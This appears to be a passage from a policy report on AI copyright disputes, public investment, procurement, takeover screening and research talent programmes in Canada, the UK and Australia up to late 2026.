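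The main case began in November 2024, when the Toronto Star, Postmedia, The Globe and Mail, The Canadian Press and CBC/Radio-Canada sued OpenAI in Ontario. They say that OpenAI copied their articles without permission and in breach of their websites' terms. They are asking for up to C$20,000 per work, the maximum statutory damages under the Copyright Act. If a court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright in 100,000 articles, damages could range from C$50 million, at the usual minimum of C$500 per work for commercial infringement, to C$2 billion. Judges can award less than the usual minimum when a case involves very many works.

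OpenAI argued that Ontario's courts should not hear the publishers' lawsuit. In November 2025 the court ruled that it could hear the case, but did not decide whether OpenAI had infringed copyright. If the publishers win, developers that collect material from Canadian websites may be liable in Canada even when they train abroad. Canadian law would then give them less reason to avoid training in Canada, since training elsewhere would not protect them from the claim.

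Developers based in Canada can also face copyright claims abroad. In February 2025, a group of publishers that included the Toronto Star sued Toronto-based Cohere in New York.

### Australia refuses an exception

Australia has the most at stake in the near term because developers there have tied specific investments to a change in the law. According to iTnews' *Government rules out AI training exemption in copyright laws*, Scott Farquhar, co-founder of the software company Atlassian and head of the Tech Council, called in July 2025 for a legal right to train AI on creative work. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, then asked for views on a copyright exception.

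That October, Michelle Rowland, the attorney-general, ruled out an exception. The Attorney-General's Department said it would let developers use Australian works "for free and without permission". The department asked its reference group of creators, technology firms and other interested bodies to look instead at paid collective licensing and cheaper ways for owners to enforce their rights. The government repeated its refusal in its reply to a Senate inquiry, reproduced in Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026).

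Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, met politicians and data centre developers in Australia in March and April 2026 while looking for a second place to train Claude, according to *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (So, 2026). A Treasury briefing for the meeting with Jim Chalmers, the treasurer, described a possible investment of US$15 billion (A$21.6 billion) as "contingent on clarity of copyright settings".

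According to the briefing, Anthropic wanted to know what it would owe and how it could deal with the "long tail" of small rights holders, whom it would struggle to find and pay one by one. It was not asking for an outright exemption. Its request was narrower than its critics describe, but a rule that covers these small rights holders in advance has to let the developer copy some works before their owners agree.

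AI companies also offered to pay into a fund for creators every year in return for an exemption. David Pocock, an independent senator, alleged that ministers were considering a deal with at least A$50 billion of data centre investment and about A$350 million a year for the fund. The government called his description inaccurate. On those figures, the fund would receive about A$3.5 billion over ten years, or 7 per cent of A$50 billion. Much of the fund's money might leave Australia, because the copyright treaties would probably require the fund to pay foreign authors on the same terms as Australian ones.

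Stanciuc reported that Labor was divided, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese appeared to settle the argument on 15 July. In a speech at the University of Sydney, he promised that no company would train on Australian work without the artist's control, including over the price. "Anything less, is theft," he said, according to AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026). News Corp and the recording industry both welcomed the speech.

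### The two opt-out proposals

Two months later Pocock tabled confidential government slides in the Senate, titled "AI on Australian Terms". The slides contained two options, and both would let developers train on a work unless its owner had "digitally protected" it, according to Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026).

Under the collective option, a developer would first make a deal with a central administrator or with collecting societies, which license works for many owners at once. The deal would also cover owners in the same field who had never joined a society, an arrangement known as extended collective licensing. The developer could then train on every work in that field that its owner had not protected, and the administrator or society would distribute the fees.

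Under the quota option, a developer would negotiate separate licences with rights holders until it met the quota. It could then train on all other unprotected material without paying more. The slides give no size or duration for the quota, according to EconoTimes' *Some Grayndler Artists Question Australia's AI Copyright Options* (2026), so neither developers nor rights holders can work out what the option is worth.

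Under the collective option, a novelist who belongs to no collecting society and has done nothing to protect her books would still receive some payment, at a price other people had negotiated. Under the quota option, she would be paid only if her publisher had one of the deals. A developer would choose the deals that were cheapest or gave it the best data. Big news and music companies could benefit from that, but everyone else would have given up their bargaining power and received nothing in return.

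Opting out would also be difficult in practice. A newspaper can put instructions on its own website asking automated programs not to copy it, but a novelist cannot control copies of her book on other people's sites. Neither option delivers what Albanese promised in July. An owner could refuse only if she found out in time and had the technical means, and she could not set her own price and wait for an offer.

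### Replies from creators, the opposition and officials

Michaelia Cash, the shadow attorney-general, called the plan "a text and data mining exception with an opt-out bolted on". That is a fair description of the quota option but less so of the collective option, which would make developers pay for the works they used. Sarah Hanson-Young of the Greens accused the government of consulting in secret to please big technology companies.

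Dean Ormston, who runs the music licensing body APRA AMCOS, said developers should say what they need "and we'll negotiate a price". APRA AMCOS told a parliamentary committee that no major AI platform had asked for a licence in Australia in four years. The Copyright Agency (2026), which represents authors, publishers and visual artists, knew of no market failure in licensing text and images.

Developers say they cannot negotiate with everyone. Rod Sims, the former head of Australia's competition regulator, disagreed in a November speech covered by Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026), saying that supermarkets, Spotify and Netflix deal with far more suppliers. The comparison works for news, books and recorded music, where a few hundred deals could cover most of what a developer wants, but not for the open web, where millions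 of people own the text and many of them are anonymous. Australia could require licences for news, books and recorded music and use a collective scheme only for the open web, which would be closer to Albanese's promise than either option on the slides.

Sims also said that the law had the same effect in Australia and the United States, so AI companies were seeking in Australia "what they cannot get in the USA". This overstates the similarity, because Australia has no defence as open-ended as fair use, which two American judges had accepted for training. But he is right that American developers have no guarantee at home that training is lawful, so a firm that won a clear exemption in Australia would be better off there than in California.

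Foreign rights holders also objected, because a training run in Australia would copy their work too. The News Media Alliance (2026) and dozens of other organisations wrote to Albanese that the country risked becoming a place "to launder infringement worldwide". They also said the proposals would clearly breach several treaties, which limit exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with an owner's normal sales or unreasonably harm the owner. Japan and the EU belong to most of the same treaties and have exceptions of their own, so the breach is less clear than the letter suggests. A better argument is that the main copyright treaty, the Berne Convention, forbids making protection depend on formalities, and a duty to protect every work digitally looks rather like a formality.

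The Australian constitution may also be an obstacle. Sims warned that overseas owners could challenge the plan as an acquisition of property without "just terms". The High Court has also struck down a scheme similar to a payment fund. In 1989 parliament put a levy on blank cassettes to compensate musicians for home taping, and in 1993 the court ruled that the levy was an improperly enacted tax.

Officials defended the aim of bringing training to Australia, chiefly on security grounds. Jenna Priestley of the Attorney-General's Department told the committee that copyright was the developers' "key concern", according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026). She also argued that local training could help creators, because Australian copyright owners get very little control or payment when developers use their work abroad, and the government would have more leverage over companies that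 trained in Australia.

Priestley's argument is stronger than most creators admit, because current law has protected Australian works from copying almost only in Australia. But the leverage lasts only as long as the developer wants to stay. A company can move its next training run much more easily than a mine or a factory, and it would probably say so whenever the government demanded more.

### The position in December 2026

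Rowland said on 29 September that the government was considering a broad range of approaches and favoured voluntary licensing. The public consultation closed on 9 October. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an international group, complained in November that the government had still released no legislative text.

Australia's parliamentary committee on AI published its final report on 24 November. Recommendation 31 asks the government to make it "easier and fairer" for creators to get paid by companies that train large language models in Australia, with strong penalties for companies that do not comply. *AI is learning from creators’ work* (Bansal, 2026) points out that the committee does not say how the payments would work. The committee wants to strengthen copyright and keep Australia attractive to AI investors.

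The opposition seems to have moved closer to the government. Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026) reports that the Coalition backed finding a new way to pay artists, two months after Cash called for the existing law to be enforced. The Coalition has backed only the principle and could still vote against either of the September options. The music industry still opposes changing the law.

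Four days before the committee reported, Shine Lawyers began investigating a class action against OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Anthropic. Bansal sees a conflict, because a payment scheme assumes that training can go ahead if companies pay, while the claimants would argue that it needed consent. The case would also face the same obstacle as Getty's, because Australian copyright owners may have no claim under Australian law if the companies did all their copying in America.

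The Australian government expects to publish draft legislation in early 2027. Until legislation passes, a developer that trains models in Australia on unlicensed works risks infringing the copyright in each work.

### Would a change in the law bring training?

Developers say that changing copyright law might lead them to train models in Australia. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, said in September that the company was not ready to discuss local training until it got past "the gating problem of the copyright barriers". OpenAI has not promised to train in Australia if those barriers are removed. Anthropic's A$21.6 billion is a proposal in a Treasury briefing. Neither company has published a contract that would oblige it to train in Australia if the law changes.

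The order of events favours the developers, because Parliament would have to act before the companies decided whether to build. Ministers could protect themselves by giving permission only to companies that had already committed money, or by making the permission expire after five years if no one had trained a large model in the country. The slides that Pocock tabled apparently contained no such condition.

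Some of the investment does not depend on copyright. Anthropic signed its September deal for part of a proposed Queensland data centre, which the local council had yet to approve, in order to run Claude under the existing law. Any estimate of what a new law would bring should leave such projects out. Suppose that reform raised the chance of a separate A$21.6 billion training project from 10 to 40 per cent. The expected gain would be

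(0.40 − 0.10) × A$21.6 billion ≈ A$6.5 billion

and much of that would go on imported chips. The probabilities are guesses, but ministers who count the whole A$21.6 billion are assuming that the change in the law would settle the matter by itself.

Experience abroad gives little support for the idea that a broad copyright exception for training attracts frontier AI development. Japan has had such an exception for almost eight years and Singapore for five. Japan has attracted an OpenAI office and has a respected start-up, Sakana AI, and Japanese companies train their own language models. Singapore's national AI programme has built models for South-East Asian languages. But no leading developer has disclosed training a frontier model in either country. China has no express exception for commercial training, yet its developers are closer to the frontier than any others outside the United States.

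The comparison with Japan and Singapore is not entirely fair to Australia. Electricity is expensive in Japan, and Singapore has so little land and power that it stopped approving new data centres for about three years. Australia has space for very large sites, so copyright may hold it back more than it held back Singapore.

Anthropic has another reason to care about copyright liability because it plans to list on the stock market, and investors dislike open-ended liabilities. It has already agreed to pay US$1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit. A careful developer probably would not put a major training run in Australia under the present law. If the law changed, the developer would still compare Australia with Texas on power, chips and speed of construction, and the proposed conditions on companies that train in Australia would make the country less attractive.

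## State investment, procurement and control of takeovers

Cheap compute, land and more permissive copyright law may persuade a company to work in a country, but they don't determine who owns it. An American firm can buy a start-up that trained its first models on Isambard-AI, or the founders can move it to California. Governments can try to keep the company by buying shares in it, giving it contracts or blocking its sale.

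### How promising companies leave

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, when it had fewer than 100 employees and almost no sales. DeepMind kept its London headquarters and its staff grew many times over, largely because Google funded years of losses, which few British investors would have done. In 2019 the parent group wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it, nearly three times the purchase price. But The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for more legal independence, and that Google ended the talks in 2021.

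Yoshua Bengio and several partners founded Element AI in Montréal in 2016 to build AI tools for businesses. It raised about US$257 million, some of it from the Quebec government and the province's public pension manager, but found few paying customers. ServiceNow, a Californian software company, bought it in late 2020 for a reported US$230 million, less than investors had put in. Element AI's public shareholders did not prevent the sale, because the company had no better offer. ServiceNow kept a research lab in Montréal but dropped most of the existing business, and many employees lost their jobs.

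Canada has since lost several designers of AI chips. The American chip company AMD took on Untether AI's engineers in 2025. In August 2026 AMD agreed to buy Taalas, which builds particular AI models directly into silicon, as Nichols (2026) reported in *US chip giant AMD to acquire Taalas*. Tenstorrent has not been bought, but it moved its headquarters to the United States in 2023 to make fundraising easier, and it raised another US$1.5 billion in October 2026, according to Scott (2026), in *Tenstorrent secures $1.5 billion USD*. About 200 of its employees still work in Toronto, according to Soltys (2026), in *Did Canada lose its AI chip champions?*, so Canada kept some of the researchers. Tenstorrent still wants Canadian public money and met officials five times in six months, according to McIntyre (2026), in *Tenstorrent is lobbying Ottawa for data-centre funding and sovereign AI contracts*.

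The Council of Canadian Innovators, an industry group, says Canadian tech companies are sold early because they struggle to find customers, capital and skilled staff at home (Nichols, 2026, *Canadian tech firms are selling to foreign buyers*). The council has an interest in saying this because its members would benefit from more public spending, but Tenstorrent gave much the same reasons for leaving Canada.

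### The UK's Sovereign AI fund

The UK's Sovereign AI Fund works like a venture capital firm with £500 million of public money. It advertises investments of £1 million to £10 million, from a company's first funding round to its growth stage, although its website's description for search engines gives a maximum of £20 million. A company can also get up to one million GPU hours on public supercomputers, worth about £2 million at an assumed £2 an hour. According to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*, companies that receive investment also get visa decisions within a working day and an initial ten free visas for researchers.

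A small team chooses the companies, much as a private fund would. Its first chair, James Wise, is a partner at the London investment firm Balderton Capital, and Joséphine Kant leads the investing. The team buys shares on "market terms", which are terms a private investor would accept. British law does not treat such an investment as a subsidy, so the team can move faster.

But investing on market terms also makes it doubtful that the fund adds investment, since private investors might well have made the same deals. The GPU hours, visas and introductions to government customers are harder to get elsewhere, so they probably make more difference than the money.

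The fund does not require British ownership. According to *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*, a company counts as anchored in the UK if its founders, leadership, operating headquarters or a large share of its staff are there. Canada's new test for cloud providers, which requires Canadian ownership, would exclude some of the companies the British fund supports.

How much say the fund gets depends on the company's value:

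share of the company = investment ÷ value of the company after the round

With £10 million, the fund could buy 20 per cent of a start-up worth £50 million but only 0.2 per cent of one worth £5 billion. It can influence very young companies, but those that foreign buyers are most likely to want may already be too expensive for it to buy a large stake.

### The companies in the portfolio

By August 2026 Sovereign AI had bought shares in five companies and supported 11 in all, including those that received only compute. Its first equity investment was in Callosum, which makes software for running AI efficiently across different kinds of chip.

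Ineffable Intelligence comes closest to being a frontier developer. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, founded it in London to build systems that learn mainly by trial and error instead of from human writing. The company raised about US$1 billion in its first funding round, led by American venture capital firms. Sovereign AI's usual maximum of £10 million is a little over 1 per cent of that, so Silver would almost certainly have started the company without the government.

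Isomorphic Labs is already foreign-owned. Alphabet, Google's parent company, set it up in 2021 to design drugs using DeepMind's research, and it raised US$600 million in 2025 in a round led by Thrive Capital of New York. Its models of proteins and drug molecules are among the best in their field, but they are not general-purpose. A small public stake gives taxpayers a small share of the profit and leaves Alphabet in control.

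Fractile designs chips in London and Bristol and does not build frontier models. In November 2026 it raised more than £500 million at a valuation above £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). Sovereign AI and the British Business Bank invested alongside others including Alphabet's growth fund, CapitalG, and the American firms Lightspeed and Redpoint. OLIX, another chip designer and Sovereign AI's fifth equity investment, had raised US$220 million earlier in the year.

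These may turn out to be good investments. But the larger companies could all raise money from wealthy American investors, who will eventually want to sell their shares to whoever pays most.

### Lumen Sovereign

The most ambitious model project with Sovereign AI's support comes from Cosine, a start-up that makes an AI coding assistant. Cosine was one of six companies to get compute when the fund launched. In June 2026 it announced Lumen Sovereign, which it calls Britain's first sovereign frontier model and plans to train on Isambard-AI. *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) lists 11 organisations that signed memoranda of understanding to help shape the model, including BT, HSBC and BAE Systems. Three of the 11 are the British arms of French, Italian and Spanish companies.

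At that point Lumen Sovereign was a plan with prospective customers. The standard maximum allocation of one million GPU hours is about a third of what DeepSeek reported using to train V3. With that allocation, Cosine could adapt an existing open-weight model or train a fairly small one from scratch. Either could be valuable to a bank that wants to keep its code on its own machines, but neither would be a frontier model.

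The bank could also download an open-weight model for free and run it in the same way. Cosine will have to offer something better, perhaps greater accuracy on its customers' own software, or training data and methods that British security officials can inspect.

### The government as an early customer

A contract can help a young company more than an investment of the same size, because the founders give up no shares and other buyers can see that a customer trusts the product. Sovereign AI runs a £180 million research and development procurement scheme on this principle. The Cabinet Office named the scheme's first two winners on 2 December 2026.

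Arondite, a defence technology company, won £3.1 million to let the armed forces switch between AI models from different suppliers without replacing the systems underneath. If an American developer withdrew its model, the Ministry of Defence could change to another more easily. Doubleword won £2 million to give the government access to open-weight models on British infrastructure for 18 months, and it aims to halve the cost of each unit of AI output. Neither contract pays for frontier training, but they do more for secure access than most of the fund's equity investments, and together they account for less than 3 per cent of the scheme.

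The winners must do all the project work in the UK, but they keep the intellectual property. Keeping it makes the scheme attractive to founders and their investors. It also means that a foreign company could later buy Arondite and get technology that British taxpayers helped to develop.

The government's advance purchase of British inference chips, worth almost £150 million, divides the risk differently from a research contract, in which the customer pays for development even if the results disappoint. Under an advance market commitment, the customer usually pays only if the product meets an agreed standard. If a chip has a 50 per cent chance of working and, if it works, a 50 per cent chance of finding enough buyers, the designer has a 25 per cent chance of success. A guaranteed buyer raises that to 50 per cent, but the designer still bears the risk that the chip does not work.

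Fractile and OLIX each have a chip contract and an investment from Sovereign AI. The government can therefore raise the value of its own shares by ordering more chips, which is a good reason for someone outside the fund to decide whether the chips are worth buying.

The Canadian government similarly wants to use its Buy Canadian procurement policy to become an "anchor customer" for growing AI companies, so that they have revenue and a reference when they try to sell abroad. Soltys points out that the policy defines a Canadian company loosely enough to include Walmart Canada. Tenstorrent might also qualify, in which case the policy would give companies little reason to stay in Canada.

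### Canada becomes a shareholder

Canada's federal government has traditionally given technology companies grants and loans or invested in private venture funds. Its 2026 AI strategy created the C$500 million Canadian Tech Growth Fund, which will provide "flexible growth capital" and sometimes buy shares in companies (Scott, 2026, *Canada’s AI strategy looks to shift government from startup supporter to stakeholder*). The C$25 billion Canada Strong Fund, a new sovereign wealth fund, may invest in the same companies. In October, the government also put C$675 million towards later-stage companies in AI and other sectors (Kervin, 2026, *Ottawa moves to strengthen venture and growth capital investment in Canada*).

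Evan Solomon has considered going further by having the government lead investment rounds (Cole, 2026, *AI minister says Ottawa considering taking the lead on AI investment rounds*). The lead investor negotiates the price and terms that the others accept, so officials would need to be much better at valuing companies than if they joined a round on a private firm's terms.

Laurent Carbonneau of the Council of Canadian Innovators doubted that the prospect of a government shareholder would encourage anyone to grow a company in Canada. Lucy Hargreaves, who runs the think tank Build Canada, would rather the government made it easier for private investors to back companies. Both have a point about ordinary start-ups. Lower taxes or simpler rules could help these companies without officials having to choose among them, but they would not have brought Cohere C$1.6 billion quickly.

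### The stake in Cohere

On 29 October 2026 Mark Carney announced that the government would buy up to C$1.6 billion of shares in Cohere. That is more than three times the size of the growth fund, and probably the largest federal equity investment ever in a single private technology company, according to *Why Canada's Cohere stake has struck a nerve* (Scott, 2026). Nvidia, Bell and Germany's Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, are also investing.

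Cohere is trying to raise C$7 billion at a valuation of C$35.7 billion (Dina, 2026, *‘Frontier fatalism’*), and Cohere (2026) described the October announcement as an initial close. If that valuation includes the new money, the government's share is about

C$1.6 billion ÷ C$35.7 billion ≈ 4.5 per cent

The government is also investing late. The same sum would have bought a share roughly three times as large in 2025, when investors valued Cohere at about US$7 billion.

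According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), by 2030 Cohere must create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada and commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure there. It must also keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters. The government will pay in stages and check progress, so it has some leverage until the last payment, after which it will be a small shareholder.

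The published conditions of the Cohere deal do not include a veto over a sale of the company. In November, venture capitalists were still asking what control the deal gave Ottawa and what milestones Cohere had to meet. A government can get a veto without buying a large stake. The UK, for example, holds a special share in Rolls-Royce that protects the company from foreign control.

It is hard to judge how much the government's investment changed what Cohere did. The company would have had to buy compute and hire engineers anyway, though perhaps not in Canada. In September, The Globe and Mail reported talks about raising US$2 billion to US$3 billion from the government and existing backers (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere*). The later target was C$7 billion, or about US$5 billion. The increase suggests strong private demand, unless the private investors were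 counting on the government to invest.

### Cohere's models and its German merger

Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. But Cohere's models trail those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by a wide margin in general ability, and the company competes on security and cost instead. It designed Command A, released in 2025, to run on two GPUs, so that a bank or ministry can run the model on its own premises and keep its data there.

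Carney's government expects the investment to produce "far more advanced models". At the C$4 per GPU hour assumed earlier, Cohere's C$1.7 billion commitment would pay for about 425 million hours, only about a fifth more than Grok 4's training took. Cohere would have to spread those hours over several years and use many of them to serve customers, so it is unlikely to catch the leading developers even with the new money.

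In April 2026 Cohere announced a merger with Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company that Germans had once hoped would become a frontier developer of their own (Karadeglija, 2026, *Ottawa investing up to $1.6B in Canadian AI company Cohere*). The two companies signed an agreement in September, reportedly worth US$20 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*), and the merger was almost complete by late October. Cohere (2026) promised to invest in Canada and Germany and to adopt governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty.

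The merger should help Cohere sell to European governments, which is probably worth more to it than Aleph Alpha's technology. It also gives Germany a claim on a company that Canada describes as sovereign. If both governments want the same engineers or the next data centre, Cohere will have to turn one government down.

The Canadian government could also be a large customer for Cohere. It signed a memorandum with the company in August 2025 on using AI in the public service, and its AI safety institute works with Cohere. Hargreaves complained that Ottawa was becoming "the owner, the funder, the customer and the regulator of the same companies". Soltys put this criticism to Solomon in *Why Canada invested in Cohere* (2026). Solomon defends equity stakes by arguing that Canada should build AI itself and give its best companies reasons to stay.

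Politics makes the conflict of interest worse. Mélanie Joly, the industry minister, promised in 2025 to make Cohere "a Canadian champion". A minister who has made that promise will find it hard to cancel a payment if Cohere misses a target, or to give a large contract to a better foreign product.

### Public capital in Australia

Australia has no fund dedicated to AI developers. The closest equivalent is the National Reconstruction Fund, a A$15 billion public investor that aims to put A$1 billion into critical technologies, including AI, robotics and quantum computing. In 2025 it invested A$32 million in Harrison.ai, a Sydney company whose software helps doctors read medical scans.

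The Australian government has been willing to risk much more money. In 2024 it and the Queensland government promised A$940 million in share purchases, grants and loans to PsiQuantum, a Californian company with Australian founders, to build a quantum computer in Brisbane. It could offer similar support to a frontier AI developer, but Australia has not produced one of any size, so the government would have to use the money to attract a foreign company or start a new one.

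### Laws that could block a sale

All three governments can stop a foreign takeover, under different tests.

| | Main law | Deals that need approval | Grounds for refusal | Closest case to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | National Security and Investment Act 2021 | Purchases of more than 25% of a company in 17 sensitive fields, including parts of AI | National security | Blocked a Chinese firm's licence for image-sensing technology from Manchester in 2022 |
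| Canada | Investment Canada Act | Takeovers above about C$2 billion by private American buyers; ministers can review smaller deals for security | "Net benefit" to Canada, or national security | Ordered the Canadian arm of the camera maker Hikvision to close in 2025 |
| Australia | Foreign Acquisitions and Takeovers Act 1975 | Takeovers above about A$1.5 billion by private American buyers; any size if the business is sensitive for security | National interest or national security | No known case |

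None of the three countries has publicly blocked the sale of a company that builds general-purpose AI models. British ministers had little power to stop Google buying DeepMind in 2014, because merger law then depended mostly on turnover or market share. Element AI's price was far below Canada's threshold for a net benefit review, so the government could have blocked that sale only on national security grounds. The UK's new law was in force by 2024, when Japan's SoftBank bought Graphcore, a struggling AI chip designer in Bristol, but the government let the sale go through.

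The British Act's definition of AI covers systems used for identifying people or objects, for advanced robotics and for cyber security. Some of a general model developer's work might fall outside it, but ministers can also call in deals that companies did not have to notify. They may act only on national security grounds, so they could not block a takeover simply to keep profits or jobs in Britain. Canada's test is broader. At Cohere's present valuation, any American takeover would need ministers to agree that it was of net benefit to the country, so the Canadian government already had a way to keep Cohere out of foreign hands before it bought shares in the company.

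The law would not have stopped a move like Tenstorrent's, because officials may have no takeover to review when a company moves its headquarters but keeps the same owners. The condition that Cohere keep its headquarters in Canada covers that kind of move. Screening also does little when a buyer hires a company's engineers instead of acquiring the company, as AMD did with Untether AI.

Blocking takeovers can discourage investment in start-ups, even when it keeps a company in the country. Investors in start-ups make most of their money when somebody buys the company or it lists on a stock market. If they expect ministers to reject American buyers, they will pay less for early shares, and some founders will incorporate in Delaware from the start. The UK, Canada and Australia have mostly used their powers against Chinese buyers. Refusing an American buyer would also strain relations with the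 country that supplies their chips.

Attaching conditions to a takeover is sometimes better than blocking it. When SoftBank bought Arm, the Cambridge chip designer, for £24 billion in 2016, it gave legally binding promises to keep the headquarters in Cambridge and double the British workforce within five years. SoftBank kept both promises, but they did not prevent it from listing Arm's shares in New York in 2023.

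### A national developer or a speciality

No frontier company needs the sums these governments are offering. Alphabet spent about US$27.9 billion on capital investment, mostly on servers and data centres, in the last three months of 2025, and it planned to spend about twice as much in 2026 as in all of 2025. The table uses exchange rates of US$1.33 to the pound, C$1.40 to the US dollar and US$0.69 to the Australian dollar.

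| Public money | Amount | Share of one Alphabet quarter |
|---|---|---|
| UK Sovereign AI fund | £500 million | 2.4% |
| UK research and development procurement scheme | £180 million | 0.9% |
| Canadian Tech Growth Fund | C$500 million | 1.3% |
| Canada's stake in Cohere | C$1.6 billion | 4.1% |
| Australian target for critical technologies | A$1 billion | 2.5% |

Cohere's entire C$7 billion round, including private money, would cover less than a fifth of Google's spending in that quarter. For its own developer to match Google, a government would have to spend more each year than these countries have spent on AI in total so far.

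Governments still have reasons to back a national developer that stays behind the frontier. They can keep using its models if an American supplier withdraws, and can point to them as an alternative when negotiating prices. The company also trains engineers who may start other companies, as DeepMind's have done in London. But free open-weight models offer much of the same security of supply and bargaining power. Cohere is worth supporting on these grounds only if its models are better than the free ones for sensitive work, or if officials trust them more because the best open-weight models come from China. The second condition is quite plausible for defence, but much less so for routine business tasks such as sorting invoices.

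The alternative is to specialise in something that frontier developers need and cannot easily get elsewhere. The UK seems to be moving this way by investing in inference chips, biology and efficient ways to run models. The UK Sovereign AI Fund concedes that the country "does not need to build every model". A chip designer can reach the front of its field with hundreds of millions of pounds, whereas a general model developer now needs tens of billions. Specialising in chips may also give the government more influence, if the chips are good enough for foreign developers to depend on.

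Specialist companies are easier to buy, though. Taalas, Untether AI and Graphcore all worked on chips and were small enough for a larger company to absorb. If Nvidia offered to buy Fractile, Sovereign AI's stake would probably be far too small to block the sale, and most of the other shareholders would be tempted to accept. The deal would need approval because computing hardware is one of the 17 fields in the British Act. Ministers would then have to decide whether losing a chip designer to an American company threatened national security.

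## Research institutes, fellowships and visas

A government may be able to keep a company's headquarters in the country by owning shares in it, but the researchers can still resign and move abroad. To keep researchers in the country, it can pay for university posts, train more students or make it easier for foreigners to come. Paying for a post supports one known person, who usually has other offers. Training costs less per person, but new graduates can go anywhere. Easier visas cost almost nothing, but they help only foreigners who already want to come, and they don't stop citizens from leaving.

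Canada has tried all three since 2017, so it provides the longest test.

### How Canada got its scientists

CIFAR, which later ran much of Canada's national AI strategy, was founded in 1982 and started a programme on AI and robotics the next year, according to ISED (2022). It helped bring Geoffrey Hinton to the University of Toronto in 1987. In 2004 it backed his research programme on neural networks, an approach most of the field had given up on. Yoshua Bengio, in Montréal, joined the programme. Richard Sutton, who works on reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error), moved to the University of Alberta in 2003 with provincial funding and later became a CIFAR associate fellow.

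These researchers cost Canada little because few others wanted to hire them. That changed in 2012, when Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won an image recognition contest with a neural network. Google bought their start-up the next year and hired all three. Hinton kept a part-time post in Toronto, but Sutskever went to California and later co-founded OpenAI. When the federal government announced its AI strategy in 2017, it had to compete for researchers with some of the world's richest companies.

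### The Canada CIFAR AI Chairs

The strategy set aside C$86.5 million, or 69 per cent of its budget, for the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which are five-year awards to university researchers. One of the three national institutes (Mila, Vector or Amii) nominates each researcher, and CIFAR approves the appointment. The researchers may also hold jobs in industry. At one institute, 42 per cent of the chair money went on graduate students and 40 per cent on supplements to professors' salaries.

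In May 2026 CIFAR appointed 22 new chairs and renewed 20 others at a cost of C$24 million, according to Davidson (2026), in *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent*. That gives an average for each chair of

C$24 million ÷ 42 ÷ 5 years ≈ C$114,000 a year

If the professors divide the money as that institute did, each gets about C$46,000 (US$33,000) on top of a university salary, and slightly more to spend on students. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about US$1.5 million per employee in 2025, some 45 times the salary supplement. A chair therefore can't match such pay, but it can make an academic job more attractive to someone who wants students and the freedom to choose problems.

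The June 2026 strategy promised to increase the number of chairs from 130 to nearly 200. BetaKit's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* reported this as an increase of about 70. But CIFAR already had 143 chairs, the starting figure in University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization*, so the real increase is about 57. At the average cost of the May awards, 57 chairs would cost C$33 million over five years, about 2 per cent of what the government is putting into Cohere.

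The promise came just in time, as the May awards used up the last of the programme's C$162.2 million (Hemmadi, 2026, *Canada's AI research program names final batch of professors*). CIFAR and the institutes had asked for another C$186 million to extend the programme to 2036, warning that Canada would soon have no way to recruit more AI researchers.

About three-quarters of the May awards went to researchers tied to Amii, which has been recruiting people who can apply AI to other fields. Its new chairs include a biologist from Florida and a specialist in AI policy. These appointments have little to do with building frontier models, though they may do a lot for Canadian science.

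### From research to start-ups

The three institutes began as places for professors and students to work together, but their role is changing. The second phase of the strategy, which began in 2021, gave them C$60 million to help businesses develop and use AI. The 2026 strategy adds C$130 million for turning research into companies, including money for founders-in-residence, who work at an institute while starting a business.

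BetaKit put the new commitments at just over C$200 million, including the Canadian AI Safety Institute's share. The institutes and CIFAR had asked for more, Hemmadi reported in *AI institutes pushed Ottawa for a $434M renewal of AI strategy*.

Mila has also raised private money. In January 2026 it launched a US$100 million fund with the investment firm Inovia Capital to back more than 55 companies started by university researchers. That averages less than US$2 million per company, which is enough to hire a small team but not to train a large model. The fund could help researchers start companies without first moving to California to find an investor.

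### What the official evaluations found

ISED has evaluated the strategy twice. For the 2022 report, it examined programme records, did 31 interviews and surveyed researchers, including 52 chairs. By March 2021 there were 105 chairs. The programme had recruited 55 of them and counted the other 50 as retained. The number of students and postdoctoral researchers that institute members supervised had risen from 504 to 1,431 in three years.

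In an earlier survey, three-quarters of the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs who replied had considered a similar job abroad. ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) repeated the question and found that 61 per cent had. For the 2025 evaluation, 72 of 120 chairs replied, and 42 per cent said their research would not have happened without CIFAR's money. Chairs supervised 310 graduates in 2023-24, almost twice the target.

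Most of this evidence comes from people the programme pays, a bias that the 2022 evaluators acknowledged. Considering a job abroad is also a long way from accepting one. Suppose that half of the 61 per cent would really have gone. The programme would then have kept about 30 researchers in every 100, at a cost of

C$571,000 ÷ 0.305 ≈ C$1.9 million for each researcher kept

over five years. That would still be good value for a leading scientist who trains others. But the one-half is a guess, and ISED could improve on it by following candidates who were offered a chair and turned it down, or whom an institute considered but did not nominate.

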